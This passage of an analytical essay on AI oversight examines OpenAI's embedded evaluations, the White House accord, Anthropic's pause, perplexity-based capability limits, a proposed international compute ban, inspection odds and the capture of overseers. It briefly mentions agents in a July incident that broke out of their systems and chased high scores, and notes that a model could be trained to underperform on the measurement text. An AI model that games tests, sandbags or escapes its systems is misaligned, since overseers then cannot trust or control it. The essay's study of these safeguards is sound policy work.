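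| Subject | What the announced terms allowed | What they withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Public and unreleased models, and versions saved during training | OpenAI selects which ones |
| Records | Relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI's promise covered only the first stage of the work |
| Staff | Conversations with researchers | Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
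| Reports | Two public reports, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about what this meant. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said that discussions were continuing and that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence them.

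Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may widen the access later, but he doesn't say how much Apollo was going to get at first. If the scope stays as Meinke described it, Apollo could test only the claim about training, and only for part of one model. It could say very little about internal use, where the July attack began. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, also considers the access too limited for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said even earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

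The other evaluators have different terms. METR is to examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, so if it found that an internal model behaved like the one behind most of the July attack, it could not include that finding in its public report.

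Embedded evaluation could greatly improve detection, because evaluators can look at a model months before its release. It does less to penalize companies for what evaluators find. Under the terms that Apollo and Transluce have described, evaluators can embarrass a company but cannot halt a training run. Coverage is also poor, since each company decides whether to invite evaluators and what to show them. Mowshowitz seems right to be glad that OpenAI voluntarily let credible evaluators in, and also right that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise.

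### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

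The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
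| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Basic company standards that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| An attempt to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping the accord | January 2027 |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should keep models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". This is a sensible response to the summer's break-outs. But a company can meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. If the other signatories do the same, hiring an auditor who sees one part of one model's training might count as compliance.

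The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord provides for no consequences if a company misses a deadline. The company would get bad publicity, and the administration might be annoyed enough to cause it problems. The accord also mentions possible future laws or regulations, which gives companies some reason to comply. These incentives are much weaker than the $1 billion fine in the example above.

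The accord covers more developers than any single company's promise because it applies the same deadlines to six rivals. But it leaves out Chinese developers, who make the best models that anyone can download. Whether auditors detect violations will depend on what they get to see. The accord's main value may be that it gives Congress a standard for judging the companies. If one of them has no auditor in January, the public will be able to see that it broke a promise its competitors kept.

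### Slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

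The delay probably gives the world very little extra time, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting.

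Counting the days a delay adds misses part of its purpose. If Anthropic's engineers spend six weeks making a model harder to steal, that work is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The delay also requires Anthropic to give something up, unlike a statement of principle. But Anthropic imposed the delay on itself and can end it whenever a competitor gets too close, and no other company has to follow.

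On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits that would bind other AI developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

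Such a limit has to be defined by some metric, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a sentence. The product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

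Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number, takes little computation, and has fallen fairly steadily as models have improved. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

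Kaplan's last point is the most serious. A company that had reached the limit on perplexity could keep making its agents better at hacking or research by rewarding them for success, without improving their text prediction. This kind of training can also teach a model to chase high scores, as the agents in July did. A company could also easily game the limit, for instance by training the version it submits for measurement to do slightly worse on the test text.

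The criticism could still be right even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may prefer a measure on which it does well. An agreement could use several measures, including how long a task an agent can complete by itself and how well it finds flaws in software. Companies would find it harder to game all of them at once, but they would have more to argue about when setting the limits. They would also need someone to decide whether a company's safeguards were adequate. If the company decided this itself, it could exceed the limit without improving its safeguards.

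### A ban on building superintelligence

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement did not include a way for governments to enforce the prohibition.

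In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a detailed plan for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would include nearly every country. The institute has long argued that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

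Their agreement limits the amount of computation that goes into training a model, counted in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that computers perform:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

These limits are strict enough to forbid training a new model even on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could still use existing models. Since better algorithms get more out of the same computation, the agreement would also forbid some research on AI algorithms, much as governments restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

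Verification relies on tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive ones that only a few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, unusual electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

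If each H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Somebody who secretly linked 100 such sites could get there in about two weeks, using chips costing about $50 million. Slow connections between the sites would make this harder, and a hundred sites are harder to hide than one, but a state or a large criminal organisation could still do it.

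Evasion also gets easier over time because better algorithms make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable, so the limits might have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues admit that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective. Kapoor and Narayanan object that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. Their objection is strong for capabilities that downloadable models already have or will soon have. It is weaker for superintelligence if building one takes tens of thousands of chips, because data centres of that size are hard to conceal, but nobody knows how many chips it would take.

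A ban could also concentrate power. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and other countries would join on terms that those two had largely set. Whoever owned the best AI when the ban began would keep that advantage. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan opens some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present race opens more. They may well be right, since a dictator with today's AI would have less power than one with a superintelligence. But a critic who thinks superintelligence is far off or fairly safe would see very little benefit to justify that risk. People would also go without cures and other benefits that more capable AI might have brought.

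On paper, this design does better than the other measures on all three tests. Breaking the ban would be a crime for a company and could bring sanctions on a country, inspectors would look for violations before training finished, and rivals would have to stop too. But no government has adopted it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and they present the agreement as an end goal that countries could approach in stages.

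### Agreement between rival states

Britain has proposed something much looser. In a speech on 30 November, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

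The G20 is a reasonable place to start because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus and cannot punish members. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. Waiting makes some sense for a country that doesn't want to drive AI companies elsewhere, but every other country could give the same reason.

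The hardest part would be checking whether countries keep their word. Arms inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or translating emails. Suppose a country declares 200 data centres, one of them runs forbidden training for 60 days, and inspectors make five surprise visits a day to declared sites chosen at random. They have a 78% chance of visiting that site during the training. If the country hasn't declared the site, the chance is zero, and inspectors have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and electricity records to find it.

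Inspectors who can tell what a data centre is computing may also learn how it does so. A government would be reluctant to let a rival's experts near its best models, especially those its army uses. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Devices that report only the amount of computation would reduce the problem, but each side would have to be certain that the other had not tampered with them.

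Human oversight is even harder to verify than computation, which an inspector can check by counting chips. A reviewer who studies each decision leaves nearly the same records as one who clicks "approve" without reading. This makes compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act hard to verify even among friendly countries with shared courts. Incident disclosure would probably be the easiest part of a Manchester Compact to check, since victims often notice an attack and can announce it themselves, as Hugging Face did. A country that hid an incident would risk being exposed by someone it didn't control.

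### Who watches the overseers

A leader planning an AI-enabled coup would have good reason to capture any body strong enough to keep AI under human control. That body would know where the chips were, decide who could train a powerful model and have the authority to shut down competitors. The White House task force is far less powerful than that, but its chairman, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence. The state, which is supposed to restrain the companies, is also one of the actors most likely to misuse what they build.

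Companies can capture their overseers too, often without bribing anyone. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get further access, so an evaluator that annoys the company may not be invited back. Money is another pressure, and not every evaluator will refuse a large buyout offer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good without being bought.

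OpenAI has argued that the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that companies can ensure safety by hosting outside organisations. OpenAI is probably right about the government's present capacity, but a government can hire experts. It can also compel a company to open its records, which the outside organisations a company hosts can't do.

The usual remedy is to divide authority. Suppose three bodies oversee frontier AI, perhaps a regulator, a court and an international inspectorate, and each has a 10% chance of falling under somebody's control within ten years. The resulting damage depends on how many must agree before a company can take a dangerous step.

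| Consent needed | Chance that captured bodies could force a step through | Chance that captured bodies could block any step |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

For a step that nobody could reverse, it makes sense to require approval from all three bodies. Captured bodies could then block useful work fairly often, perhaps to favour one company over another, but people can correct a wrongful delay later. It would help if one body's veto lapsed after, say, a month unless another body supported it. All these figures assume that the bodies fail independently. If one president appointed the heads of all three, dividing authority among them would add little protection, because the chance of losing them all could be close to 10%.

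Scher and colleagues apply a similar idea between countries. Their agreement has its own inspectors, but it also supports separate verification by the United States and China. Neither country would have to trust the council, and someone who corrupted the council would still have to fool two intelligence services. This protects the two powers from each other, but it protects smaller countries much less if the two powers cooperate at their expense.

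Public reporting lets outsiders check the evaluators. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. These reporting rights have already been useful, because without them the public might have read Apollo's reports next year without knowing how little of OpenAI's work they covered.

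Publishing every finding could reveal trade secrets or help criminals, so some findings will always go to a smaller audience. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is meant to be independent of the company's management, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. For models that OpenAI uses only internally, Transluce has to rely on OpenAI's own governing structure to act on the findings. Giving an outside regulator the right to see the same report would end that reliance, provided that someone else could check on the regulator.
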